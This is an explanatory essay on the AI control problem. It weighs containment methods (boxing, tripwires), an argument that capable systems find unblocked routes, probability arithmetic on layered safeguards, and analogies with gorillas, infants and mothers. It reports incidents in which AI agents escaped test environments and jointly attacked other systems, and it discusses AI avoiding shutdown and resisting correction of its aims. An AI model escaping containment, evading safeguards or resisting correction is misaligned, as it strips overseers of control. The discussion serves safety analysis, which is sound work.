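# Can people control an AI more capable than themselves? The analogies, proofs and tests

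## The question and the argument for a negative answer

The control problem is the problem of keeping an AI system within limits that people set for it. It is hardest when the system is better than those people at planning, persuasion, programming and any other skill that would help it get past the limits. The best-known treatment of the problem is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses that word for an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field. Researchers disagree over whether the problem can be solved, and some hold that containing such a system is provably impossible. Much of the rest of the dispute relies on comparisons with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do; with the clever slave the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about; and with mothers and infants, aircraft engines and space probes.

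Since the summer of 2026, people in this dispute have also had incidents to cite. *Godfather of AI*, Egan's CNN report that August, said that models from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their closed test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta had disclosed a similar break-in. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, told CNN that he does not expect people to keep control of smarter systems "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". He also said that nobody has a clue what AI will be like in ten years. His remarks include little of the reasoning behind his forecast about control, but that reasoning can be set out in a few premises once some terms are defined.

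### Terms

An overseer is the person, institution or weaker AI system responsible for checking, correcting or stopping another system. A safety mechanism is anything people install to keep a system's behaviour within limits, such as an off switch, a barrier, a check on its outputs or a disposition instilled by training. A system circumvents a mechanism when it brings about the outcome the mechanism was meant to prevent, by a route the designers did not block. Picking a lock and persuading a guard to open the door both count. The capability gap is how far the overseen system exceeds its overseer at the tasks that matter for control.

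The last few words of that definition address an objection from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who has argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this does them little good. His reply refutes Kelly's conclusion but not the premise that intelligence has many dimensions, which is useful here. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but has no capability gap in the relevant sense, because arithmetic alone, unlike skill at deception or at finding flaws in software, doesn't help a system get anything past an overseer.

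A guarantee that a system will never circumvent the mechanism is a stronger claim than that the chance of circumvention stays under a stated level, for a stated use and period. Engineers normally make the weaker claim and support it with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for that use. A proof that no guarantee is possible would not refute such claims, since engineers cannot guarantee that a bridge will never fail either. But the tolerable level of risk depends on the potential loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of failure per year might satisfy a firm that stands to lose some data, but it would satisfy few people if failure meant permanent loss of human control.

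### Containment and motivation

Bostrom divided the possible ways to control such an AI into two kinds. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he called them "capability control", which limits what an AI can do, and "motivation selection", which shapes what it aims at. Shorter names for them are containment and motivation. Bostrom held that either would have to be in place before a system became superintelligent. John Danaher, who discussed the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), explains that afterwards the system could have a decisive advantage over people, who might then be unable to constrain it at all.

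The simplest form of containment is boxing, which limits the channels between the system and the world. At the extreme, the system receives typed questions and can answer only yes or no. Stunting means running the system on slow hardware, with little memory or with data from one narrow field. Tripwires are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown when the system probes its barriers, gains a new ability or shows a suspicious change in its internal processing. Bostrom found a weakness in each. A clever system might manipulate the human gatekeepers of its box. Stunting must limit the system enough to make it safe without making it useless, and data that look narrow may let a strong reasoner infer a lot about other subjects. An advanced system might subvert a tripwire, and developers may lose patience if their project keeps triggering it.

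One method Bostrom described uses a system whose only final aim is to collect secret strings of numbers, which people hand over at short intervals for good conduct. If the next string is worth nearly everything the system could still gain, the system has little reason to risk losing it by pursuing a long plot. Bostrom classed this as capability control, which Danaher found confusing because the method works through the system's aims. Bostrom doubted the scheme, partly because the system might come to distrust the people holding the strings and take precautions against them.

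Both kinds of answer are much older than the book. In the radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) considered a machine that thinks more intelligently than people do. He remarked that even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel "greatly humbled". He conceded this possibility in passing, while making a point about human pride, and did not assess whether cutting the power would work. Later writers have nonetheless treated the remark as an early proposal for an off switch.

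Eight years later, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the motivation answer. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he foresaw machines designing better machines, and thought the important thing would be to "give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, quotes the sentence in full, but writers who quote it often drop the proviso, as Gizmodo has noted. Good expected people to learn from the machine how to contain it, which presupposes that its motivation is already right.

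### The argument in four premises

Bostrom, Russell and Hinton each supply parts of the following argument.

1. Designers block the routes they foresee.
2. A more capable system can find routes they did not foresee.
3. One open route is enough.
4. The system has some reason to look for one.

So no safety mechanism comes with a guarantee.

The first premise seems obvious, but Bostrom's discussion of boxing gives a good example of why it matters. A system locked in a room without a network cable might still generate radio waves by moving electrons in its own processors. A metal cage would stop the signal, but designers would build one only if they had thought of the signal. Turing made the related point that people can program a machine without knowing the consequences of their orders, much as a gardener can plant a seed without understanding germination.

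Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a further weakness of lists of prohibitions. If developers penalise the action a system ranks highest, the system's next choice may be the most similar action that avoids the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that a behaviour the system was already attempting probably scored well on its objective, and that a similar behaviour may be just as dangerous. For example, a customer-service system scored on closing complaints might start closing them unanswered. If its developers then forbade closing a complaint without a reply, the system would score best by sending an empty reply before closing it.

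The first premise would be false if designers could block routes without foreseeing each one. They can sometimes do this by permitting a short list of actions and excluding everything else. The yes-or-no channel is one such attempt, since it rules out every message longer than one word, including messages nobody has imagined. A mathematical proof that covers every possible behaviour of a system would do the same more thoroughly. Both approaches depend on an accurate and complete description of the system and its surroundings, so a description that omits radio waves gives no protection against them.

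The capability gap enters with the second premise. Russell compares switching off a superintelligent machine with beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares". The right squares exist, but the weaker player cannot find them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the overseer, because Go players start on equal terms, while overseers choose the starting position. They decide what the system can see, what it can act on and how long it runs, and a weak chess player who begins with enough extra pieces will beat a much stronger one. So the second premise fails if no open routes remain, or if finding one takes information, time or attempts that the system does not have. Brian Clegg made a similar complaint in his review of Bostrom's book, saying that it gives too little thought to pulling the plug by hand, at the power station if necessary. Much of the dispute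 is about whether such a starting advantage survives as the gap widens. The advantage also shrinks whenever people give a system more access to get more work out of it.

Hinton voiced the third premise at the same conference, while forecasting cyberattacks. Someone had suggested that defenders may have more resources than attackers. Egan quotes him as replying that "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender must succeed every time. This is a fair warning in computer security, but it needs qualifying, because an intruder who gets through one barrier often meets another, may set off an alarm, and may do damage that the victim can repair. The premise is true without qualification only where the result of a single success cannot be corrected.

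People disagree most about the fourth premise. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has said that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that nobody needs to build it in, because a machine will do worse at almost any objective if it is switched off, so avoiding shutdown becomes a step towards the objective. "Reason" in the premise therefore does not imply resentment or a wish to be free. Ben Goertzel, another computer scientist at the Las Vegas conference, said of the July escapes that the models had no idea they were cheating and were simply trying to complete their goals.

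Russell's reasoning is sound for a machine that pursues a fixed objective and plans far enough ahead to take its own shutdown into account. How well a given AI system fits that description is an empirical question. A system might have no objective beyond the current task, or might value the overseer's ability to correct it. In either case the fourth premise could be false, and the motivation approach aims to make it false. Hinton's own remedy takes this approach, since he wants AI systems that care about people more than about themselves. The difficulty is then verifying what a system's aims are. Bostrom thought that developers could not reliably learn them by watching its behaviour. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, may behave well for as long as doing so serves those aims.

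### One open route, in numbers

The third premise has simple arithmetic behind it. If there are *n* routes around a mechanism, and the designers' block on each holds with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that every block holds is *pⁿ*. With 100 routes and blocks that are each 99% reliable, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one route is open. With 69 routes, the chance is about 50%. To be 99% sure that all 100 blocks hold, the designers would need each block to fail only about once in 10,000 cases. The same arithmetic applies over time, so a mechanism with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

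These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the designers' chances in one respect, because it covers only routes they knew about and tried to block. A single route that nobody thought of, and so nobody blocked, brings the product to zero.

Independence is also an assumption. If all 100 blocks rest on the same piece of software, so that either all hold or all fail, the chance that all hold is 99%. If the failures never coincide and exactly one block always fails, the chance is zero. So a 99% chance for each block is compatible with anything from a zero to a 99% chance that all of them hold.

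A route with several layers is open only if every layer on it fails. If each of the 100 routes has two layers that each miss 1% of the time, and the routes are still independent, the chance that at least one route is open depends on how often the second layer misses what the first one missed.

| Chance that the second layer fails where the first has failed | Chance that a given route is open | Chance that all 100 routes hold |
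|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent layers) | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 61% |
| 100% (same weakness) | 1 in 100 | 37% |

Correlation between layers hurts the designers, even though correlation between routes can help them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine correlation between layers when the layers are techniques for making AI systems safe. They concede that no single technique guarantees safety, so the field increasingly uses several redundant protections at once. They then compare seven techniques with seven ways of failing to see how far the weaknesses overlap. If all techniques failed under the same conditions, they note, stacking them would add nothing. The capability gap makes this worrying. The overseen system can itself be a common cause of failure, because the skill that gets it past one check may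 well get it past the next.

Alarms also change the odds. Suppose one route in 100 is open, the system tries routes in random order, and each failed attempt has a 10% chance of triggering a permanent shutdown. The system then reaches the open route only about 10% of the time, whereas without the alarm it would always reach it eventually. Even a rather poor alarm can therefore help a lot. But the benefit also depends on the capability gap, because it disappears if the system can work out in advance which route is open and tries only that one.

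### How to test an analogy

The arithmetic does not show how many routes there are, how reliable the blocks are or how well a system searches. Writers lack direct evidence about systems far more capable than people, so they turn to cases where a weaker party has faced a stronger one. They argue by analogy that if certain features went with a certain outcome in a familiar case, and the AI case shares those features, one should expect the same outcome. A better test of such an argument than counting resemblances is whether the shared features produced the outcome in the familiar case, and whether the AI case has some further feature that would change it.

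An exchange about Mars illustrates the test. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell objected that the comparison is persuasive because people are so unlikely to try moving billions of people there, whereas companies and governments already spend heavily on making AI more capable. He instead compared developing such AI to planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His correction is fair, and it also shows how easily an author can build an analogy to fit a conclusion.

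Analogies are more reliable when used only as counterexamples. One case of a weaker party reliably controlling a stronger one refutes the claim that this never happens, and one failure refutes the claim that it always does, but neither shows how likely people are to control a more capable AI.

The four premises indicate which features of a case are relevant, and so which questions to put to each one.

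1. Who designed whom? An overseer who shaped the other party's aims, and who can inspect and alter it, has a means of making the fourth premise false that a mere rival lacks.
2. Does the stronger party want to escape the limit? For an AI system, "want" need mean only that escape would serve whatever its behaviour is directed at.
3. Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them? Most people can confirm a completed sudoku faster than they could solve it. Where checking is this easy, an overseer can catch bad work without matching the skill behind it.
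4. Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it? If so, one open route is a setback, and the overseer can close it before the next attempt.
5. How large is the gap, at the tasks that matter for control? A mechanism that holds against a slightly more capable system may fail against a far more capable one, so a success at one size of gap is weak evidence about a much larger one.

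## Humans and other apes

Stuart Russell coined the term "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* for the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains superintelligent machines. In a passage quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he wrote that around ten million years ago the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. (Strictly, they were the common ancestors of both.) Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and Russell did not want people to end up in the same position towards such machines. He meant this as a warning and did not think the problem hopeless. He had already used the image in 2016 in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, where he wrote that solving the safety problem well enough seemed "feasible but not easy".

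Russell makes this argument about gorillas, and other writers make it about chimpanzees. Both versions start from the observation that these apes' survival depends on what people do, while nothing the apes do has a comparable effect on people. Russell attributes this to human intelligence, which he thinks gives people control over their surroundings and over other species. He infers that much more intelligent machines could put people in the gorillas' position. Few people would dispute the observation, but the inference depends on the explanation. If something other than intelligence put humans in charge, a more intelligent machine might not have it.

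### Yampolskiy's challenge

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, says in the university's *Q&A* with him that there is no precedent of "lower capability agents indefinitely staying in charge of more capable agents". He is in effect challenging critics to name a species that has indefinitely controlled a more intelligent one. He thinks nobody should develop general superintelligence until someone proves that a safety mechanism can work at any level of intelligence.

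In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) reported finding no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. In a slide presentation, Yampolskiy (2023) quoted the inventor Ray Kurzweil's claim that greater intelligence "will always find a way to circumvent measures" devised by a lesser one.

People have proposed examples, such as infants steering their mothers, but in none of them did a less intelligent species design limits for a more intelligent one. This lack of precedents would be strong evidence if many had tried and failed, but as far as anyone knows, no animal has ever tried to design a safety mechanism for a more intelligent one. The word "indefinitely" also makes the challenge almost impossible to meet, since no arrangement between any two parties has yet lasted that long. The challenge is therefore weak evidence that control would fail,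 though it is reasonable as a demand that developers carry the burden of proof, given what a failure could cost.

Yampolskiy gave a better reason on Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He said nobody has ever managed to make a human being safe, since employees steal data and spouses cheat. But people are roughly equal in power and intelligence, so a group can control any one of its members, and he argued that a huge gap would end that. Because this reason depends on the size of the gap, it doesn't rule out a group controlling someone somewhat more capable than any of its members.

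People also rely on groups to control animals stronger than themselves. Transpolitica lists three means of control: technology such as spears and enclosures, strength of numbers, and cunning. Only cunning clearly belongs to a single mind, which leaves open how much of human dominance individual intelligence explains.

### Apes and children on the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared two explanations of what sets human thinking apart from that of other apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, young children should beat apes by a similar margin at every kind of task. If the human advantage begins with a talent for learning from and communicating with others, then at some age before schooling, children should be well ahead of apes at social tasks and level with them at the rest.

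The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to three groups: 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees aged 3 to 21 at African sanctuaries, and 32 orangutans aged 3 to 10 at a care centre in Indonesia. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

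| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward after its location changes | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Using noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
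| Following someone's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Gesturing to obtain a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Children and chimpanzees did about equally well overall on the ten physical tasks. Chimpanzees did better at three, including adding up quantities, and children did better at four, with no significant difference at the other three. Children did better than both ape species at five of the six social tasks. All three groups did about equally well at the sixth, gesturing to obtain a reward.

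The fall in the apes' average score from the physical to the social tasks overstates how much worse they are at the social ones. A participant could score 33% or 50% on some tasks by guessing, and such tasks were far more common on the physical side. Humans also designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to earlier studies with the same social tasks, in which it made no significant difference whether the apes dealt with a human or a member of their own species. They also concede that the children may have led on several causal tasks because humans are unusually good at understanding unseen causes in general, including other minds.

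The most important limitation for the gorilla argument is age. The study deliberately used toddlers, whom schooling had not yet changed, and compared them with apes that were mostly much older. The tie on physical tasks is therefore weak evidence about adults. After the age of two and a half, a child's brain keeps growing while other people keep teaching the child, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The social gap at that age also need not be inborn. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that the gap arises in the first year of life. Human babies cannot yet move around, so they watch their caregivers, while young chimpanzees go off to explore.

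Some researchers think the social gap is narrower than it looks. De Saint-Laurent (2015), in *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?*, argues that Michael Tomasello, who co-wrote the 2007 study, understated the social skills of other apes in an earlier book. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that look towards the place where another individual wrongly believes an object is, even though the chimpanzees know it has gone.

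Later studies using the same kind of test make it even harder to infer a species' power from its test scores. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Yet neither macaques nor ravens control whether chimpanzees survive. If the scores fairly measure individual cognition in these species, then individual cognition is a poor guide to which of them will dominate.

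### Brains and culture

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum discussion of the chimpanzee analogy, summarizes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich's explanation, which fits these results, is that humans pull ahead because they copy each other well and live in large groups, so useful methods accumulate over many lifetimes. Most people can learn arithmetic with Arabic numerals, but few would have invented the numerals. European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked the locals' knowledge. Some isolated populations lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once their numbers fell too low.

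The writer David Chapman, quoted in the same discussion, argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made a large difference began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, he says, apparently without any increase in innate intelligence. The comparison with chimpanzees seems overstated. Another participant points out that early modern humans already depended on cooking and grinding their food, which they had to learn from each other. Hunter-gatherers had also settled Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed, whereas chimpanzees never left Africa. Still, human power has grown enormously since the first cities, and it is hard to attribute that growth to better brains.

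Culture and brains are largely compatible explanations, though. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn engineering, so the brain has to be capable of absorbing the culture. Relying on culture may in turn improve the brain. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared sociable Sumatran orangutans with more solitary Bornean ones in zoos and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. The researchers take this to mean that selection for social learning also improves an animal's ability to solve problems alone. Two species are a small sample, but the finding counts against treating social learning as separate from intelligence.

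Russell's explanation therefore needs amending. Human dominance depends on a shared stock of knowledge, on minds good enough to learn it and add to it, and on cooperation in large numbers. A machine that reasoned better than any person but could neither use and extend shared knowledge nor cooperate with many others might be no more of a threat than a brilliant person living in isolation.

There are good reasons to think AI systems can also build on accumulated knowledge. Developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they start with much of what humans have learned. One participant in the forum discussion doubts that the same program would have achieved much in 1950, without the internet to learn from. This supports the view that culture matters, but it is little reassurance now that the text exists. Software can also copy itself in seconds or minutes and does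 not lose its expertise to old age, whereas training a human expert takes decades.

AI systems have begun to cooperate, too. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that thousands of agents had worked together over four months in the breakout at OpenAI that came to light in July 2026. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave lower numbers that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This cooperation is far from a culture that builds on itself over generations, but it shows that AI systems can also have some of the advantages of a group.

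### Steps that happen only once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding accepts much of this account of human history but uses it against the analogy. He argues that humans made two advances over chimpanzees that no successor can repeat. They went from no symbolic language to a language in which they can do physics, and from no cumulative technology to a civilisation that harvests energy and stores knowledge outside the brain. He calls these zero-to-one differences. He says a machine could predict the motion of the planets somewhat more accurately than humans do, but could not repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

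His point is valid but limited. People and AI systems are both past the two steps, so the gap between them may not resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees. But an advantage can be decisive without being a zero-to-one step. Armies have crushed opponents who also had language, metalworking and written plans. A participant in the forum discussion suggests that two parties who both accumulate knowledge differ only in speed. A large enough speed advantage might be all an AI system needs to get around a safety mechanism before its overseers notice.

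Vinding also objects to a popular picture that ranks minds on a single scale, with a chimpanzee at 60, a "village idiot" at 90, Einstein at 100 and future AI systems far above. He tests it against chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. He puts a beginner at around 300, a novice at 800 and an expert at 2000 or a little more. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3600 for the best possible machine. The best human is therefore roughly 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below the best possible machine. Computers needed more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to get from beating novices to beating the world champion in 1997.

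These figures count against the idea that all human ability fits into a narrow band. They might also mean that overseers will have years to work with systems between novice and champion level, although one game is weak evidence for that, and AI may well have improved faster at other skills. But they do little to help an overseer who faces a stronger player. By Vinding's own estimate, a player who trails by 700 points, a small gap on the rating scale, scores about 1.5%, counting a draw as half a win. For Carlsen against a perfect machine, this would mean roughly three draws in a hundred games and no wins. Chess also has fixed rules and a ceiling that may be unusually near the best human play. Nobody has shown that persuading people or finding flaws in software has such a ceiling.

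The economist Robin Hanson, whom Vinding quotes, disputes some writers' claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they "seem incapable of any abstract comprehension". Humans can think abstractly and draw on computer science, neuroscience and the study of animal behaviour, so Hanson expects them to understand a good deal about many possible minds, including more capable ones. Vinding also quotes Ramez Naam, who notes that physics would limit how much even a computer built around an entire star could compute and how fast its parts could communicate.

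Hanson is probably right about goldfish, but understanding a mind in outline is not enough to predict its moves, just as knowing the rules of Go is not enough to beat AlphaGo. In an interview reposted by The Singju Post, Yampolskiy prefers a comparison with squirrels, which have no idea that people could kill them with guns or traps. Unlike squirrels, people know that there may be methods they have not thought of. They can leave a margin for the unknown and look for limits that, like the yes-or-no channel, hold even against methods nobody has imagined. General knowledge helps an overseer when it yields such a limit and the limit is tight enough to matter. The limits on Naam's star-sized computer are real but far too loose to contain an AI.

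Hanson's point refutes the claim that people could understand nothing about a superior machine, but not the weaker claim that they could not foresee how it would evade their control.

### Gorillas did not build humans

A more serious problem for the analogy is that gorillas had no part in designing, training or testing humans. Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, warns that people risk creating a machine that will outsmart them "not by accident, but by design". He means this as a criticism of AI developers, but design also gives them opportunities that gorillas never had. They can choose the training data, run the same test thousands of times and refuse to release a system they distrust.

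How much this helps depends on how well they understand the result. Yampolskiy said on the podcast The Great Simplification that a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, is essentially a large matrix of numbers. Researchers may find that one part responds to faces without learning how the whole network reaches its decisions. He adds that a very capable system might escape during testing, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

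Dog breeding suggests that people can shape how an animal behaves towards them without understanding its mind. Over many generations, people have selected dogs that fit into human life, without knowing how a dog's brain works. Herrmann and colleagues cite studies in which dogs did worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. But the breeders were much cleverer than the dogs and could usually tell which ones had turned out badly. People overseeing a more capable AI may not be able to tell when it has turned out badly.

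Gorillas had no safety mechanism, so their history cannot show that safety mechanisms fail. Their fate alone therefore cannot support a forecast about whether people will control AI, but it still illustrates how bad a failure could be.

### Cleverer animals that dominate nobody

The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* also objects that the argument has a sample size of one. Chimpanzees live alongside leopards and lions and are presumably cleverer, yet they don't control the big cats, which quite often kill them. The author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no general pattern in which cleverer animals dominate less clever ones or wipe out those that threaten them. Humans may have crossed a threshold that no other species has. There could be another above them, but the author sees no reason to be 90% confident that there is.

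This greatly weakens the general rule that the more intelligent party takes control. But it doesn't answer Yampolskiy, because leopards don't control chimpanzees either. The example shows that two species of unequal intelligence can live side by side with neither in control.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues from similar facts about evolution that even a misaligned AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. One forum participant gives a game-theoretic reason to expect restraint. In 1973 the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price used a simple game, Hawk-Dove, to explain why animals often settle a contest without a serious fight. The loser may suffer an injury that does it more harm than the prize would have done it good, so backing down can be the better choice.

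The standard game assumes equal opponents, but it can be extended to unequal ones. Suppose the prize has value *V*, losing a fight causes harm *C*, and the stronger party wins with probability *q*. If its opponent is certain to fight, the stronger party's expected value is *qV* − (1 − *q*)*C* from fighting and zero from backing down. It should therefore back down only if *C* is more than *q*/(1 − *q*) times *V*. Between equals that ratio is 1, so any harm greater than the value of the prize is enough to deter fighting. If the stronger party wins 90% of fights, the harm must be more than nine times the value of the prize, and at 99%, more than 99 times. This kind of restraint therefore disappears as the gap grows, even though the weaker party needs it more.

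People can also harm other apes without meaning to, as when farmers clear a forest and the gorillas in it lose their home. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* describes how people could lose control of the future without a fight. If AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, people will hand most decisions over to them. The same page gives the counterargument that people already own software far superior to them at its tasks, and this has not generally disempowered them. That is true so far, but a driver can tell whether a navigation program has brought her to the right town. It is less clear that an owner could judge a system that ran her company and understood it better than she did.

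### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** Neither species designed the other, and this is the largest difference from the AI case.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** Gorillas set no limits, so people never had to escape any. They wanted land, timber and meat, and the harm to gorillas followed from that. The AI parallel is a system whose aims conflict with what people need.
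3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** A gorilla can't assess a logging permit or a conservation plan at any price. People can check at least some of what an AI system produces.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** Gorillas have survived so far, but they can correct nothing. If their numbers recover, it will be because people changed their minds.
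5. **How large is the gap?** It is enormous between gorillas and a modern society, and much smaller between a chimpanzee and a toddler. Most of the difference comes from what humans have built up and can draw on, and overseers can build things up too. They can equip themselves with better tools, including other AI systems, which gorillas could never do.

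## Mothers, infants and parasites

A newborn baby can get its mother out of bed several times a night, even though it is far more helpless than a gorilla, and gorillas have almost no influence over what people do. Geoffrey Hinton wants developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him telling a conference in Las Vegas that a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

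### Hinton's proposal

Hinton gave a fuller version in an interview that December, published as a transcript in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025). He said technology executives imagine AI as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit, which he thinks is hopeless once the assistant is much cleverer than they are. A mother, by contrast, can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it. Hinton said this arrangement took a huge amount of evolution to produce, and that people would have to do the equivalent work on AI so that it cares more about them than about itself.

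An AI that can rewrite its own code could presumably delete such an instinct. Hinton replies that it would not want to. At a science festival in Tenerife in October 2026, ABC Color reports, he said that a mother whose baby is crying might rather sleep, but would not give up the instinct, because she knows the baby would suffer. A system that plans ahead will judge any change to its aims by the aims it has now, and Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most goal-seeking systems would therefore protect their aims. This supports Hinton's reply, but it applies to bad aims as well as good ones. A system whose care for people was slightly misdirected would have the same reason to keep it that way, and to resist anyone who tried to correct it.

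Hinton claimed only that "most of" the AI mothers would keep the maternal instinct. He told Zhao that people would need other AI mothers to restrain a rogue one. That could work if the mothers that keep the instinct outnumber the rogue and it has no decisive head start.

Hinton does not claim to know how to build maternal instincts into AI, as Entrepreneur's *The 'Godfather of AI' Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming With 'Maternal Instincts'* reported in 2025. When a Canadian senator asked him in February 2026 how to foster them, he answered, "We don't even know if it is possible", according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). He guessed that at most 1% of AI researchers were working on the threat to human survival. BetaKit reported that he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" at a talk in Toronto.

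It is also unclear how much control a baby has. A baby can get milk and comfort, but it has no say in where it lives or whether it sees a doctor. In the Las Vegas talk, Hinton compared a future AI's power over people to that of an adult who gets a three-year-old to do something by promising candy. That seems closer to ordinary family life than a baby controlling its mother. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he conceded that there is "not much difference in intelligence" between baby and mother, though he later presented the pair to Zhao as a case of a large difference.

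Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie reports that he would rather people treated AI as a mother than as an assistant, since they could dismiss an assistant but not a mother. If people could not dismiss an AI, they would no longer oversee it in any useful sense. Its maternal instinct would be the only safety mechanism, and people would depend on developers having got that instinct right.

### Why crying works

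A car alarm can be louder than a baby, and people who hear one usually just close the window. The baby's cry works because it pulls on a disposition the mother already has. The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation of such dispositions in 1964. A gene that makes an animal help another tends to spread when

*rB* > *C*,

where *C* is what the help costs the helper, in expected offspring, *B* is what the recipient gains, in the same unit, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, *r* is ½.

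Suppose that defending an infant reduces the defender's expected offspring by 0.2 and increases the infant's by 0.6. For the mother, *rB* is 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 she loses, so selection favours defending it. For an aunt, whose *r* is ¼, *rB* is only 0.15, so selection disfavours the same defence. For an unrelated adult, *rB* is zero.

Even a mother and her child share only some of their interests. Robert Trivers worked out the consequences in *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose another month of milk would raise an infant's chance of survival by 10 percentage points but lower that of a future sibling. The mother is equally related to both, so selection favours her weaning the infant once the sibling would lose more than 10 points. The infant has all of its own genes but shares only half of them with a full sibling, so selection favours its demanding milk until the sibling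 would lose more than 20. Mother and infant are therefore in conflict when the sibling's loss is between 10 and 20 points.

An infant cannot take milk from its mother by force, so Trivers expected it to use psychological tactics, such as exaggerating its hunger or acting younger than it is. He also expected mothers to evolve ways of telling real need from pretence. The infant's influence is therefore limited, and selection favours mothers who enforce that limit.

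Harsh conditions can severely limit a mother's care. In *Mother Nature* (1999), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy described how mothers in several periods of European history left very large numbers of infants at foundling homes. She argued that human maternal care has always depended partly on circumstances. Hinton told Zhao that a mother's care is unconditional, which overstates the care actual mothers give. He could reply that developers need not make an AI's care conditional, but evolution has never produced unconditional care, so real mothers would be weaker evidence that such a design can work.

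Hamilton's rule also explains why maternal care has lasted. Caring mothers leave more descendants, who inherit the tendency to care. An AI shares no genes with people, and the nearest substitute is developers' choice of which systems to keep and copy. This favours systems that seem caring to developers, which could include systems that have only learned to display the behaviour developers look for.

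### Cuckoos and fungi

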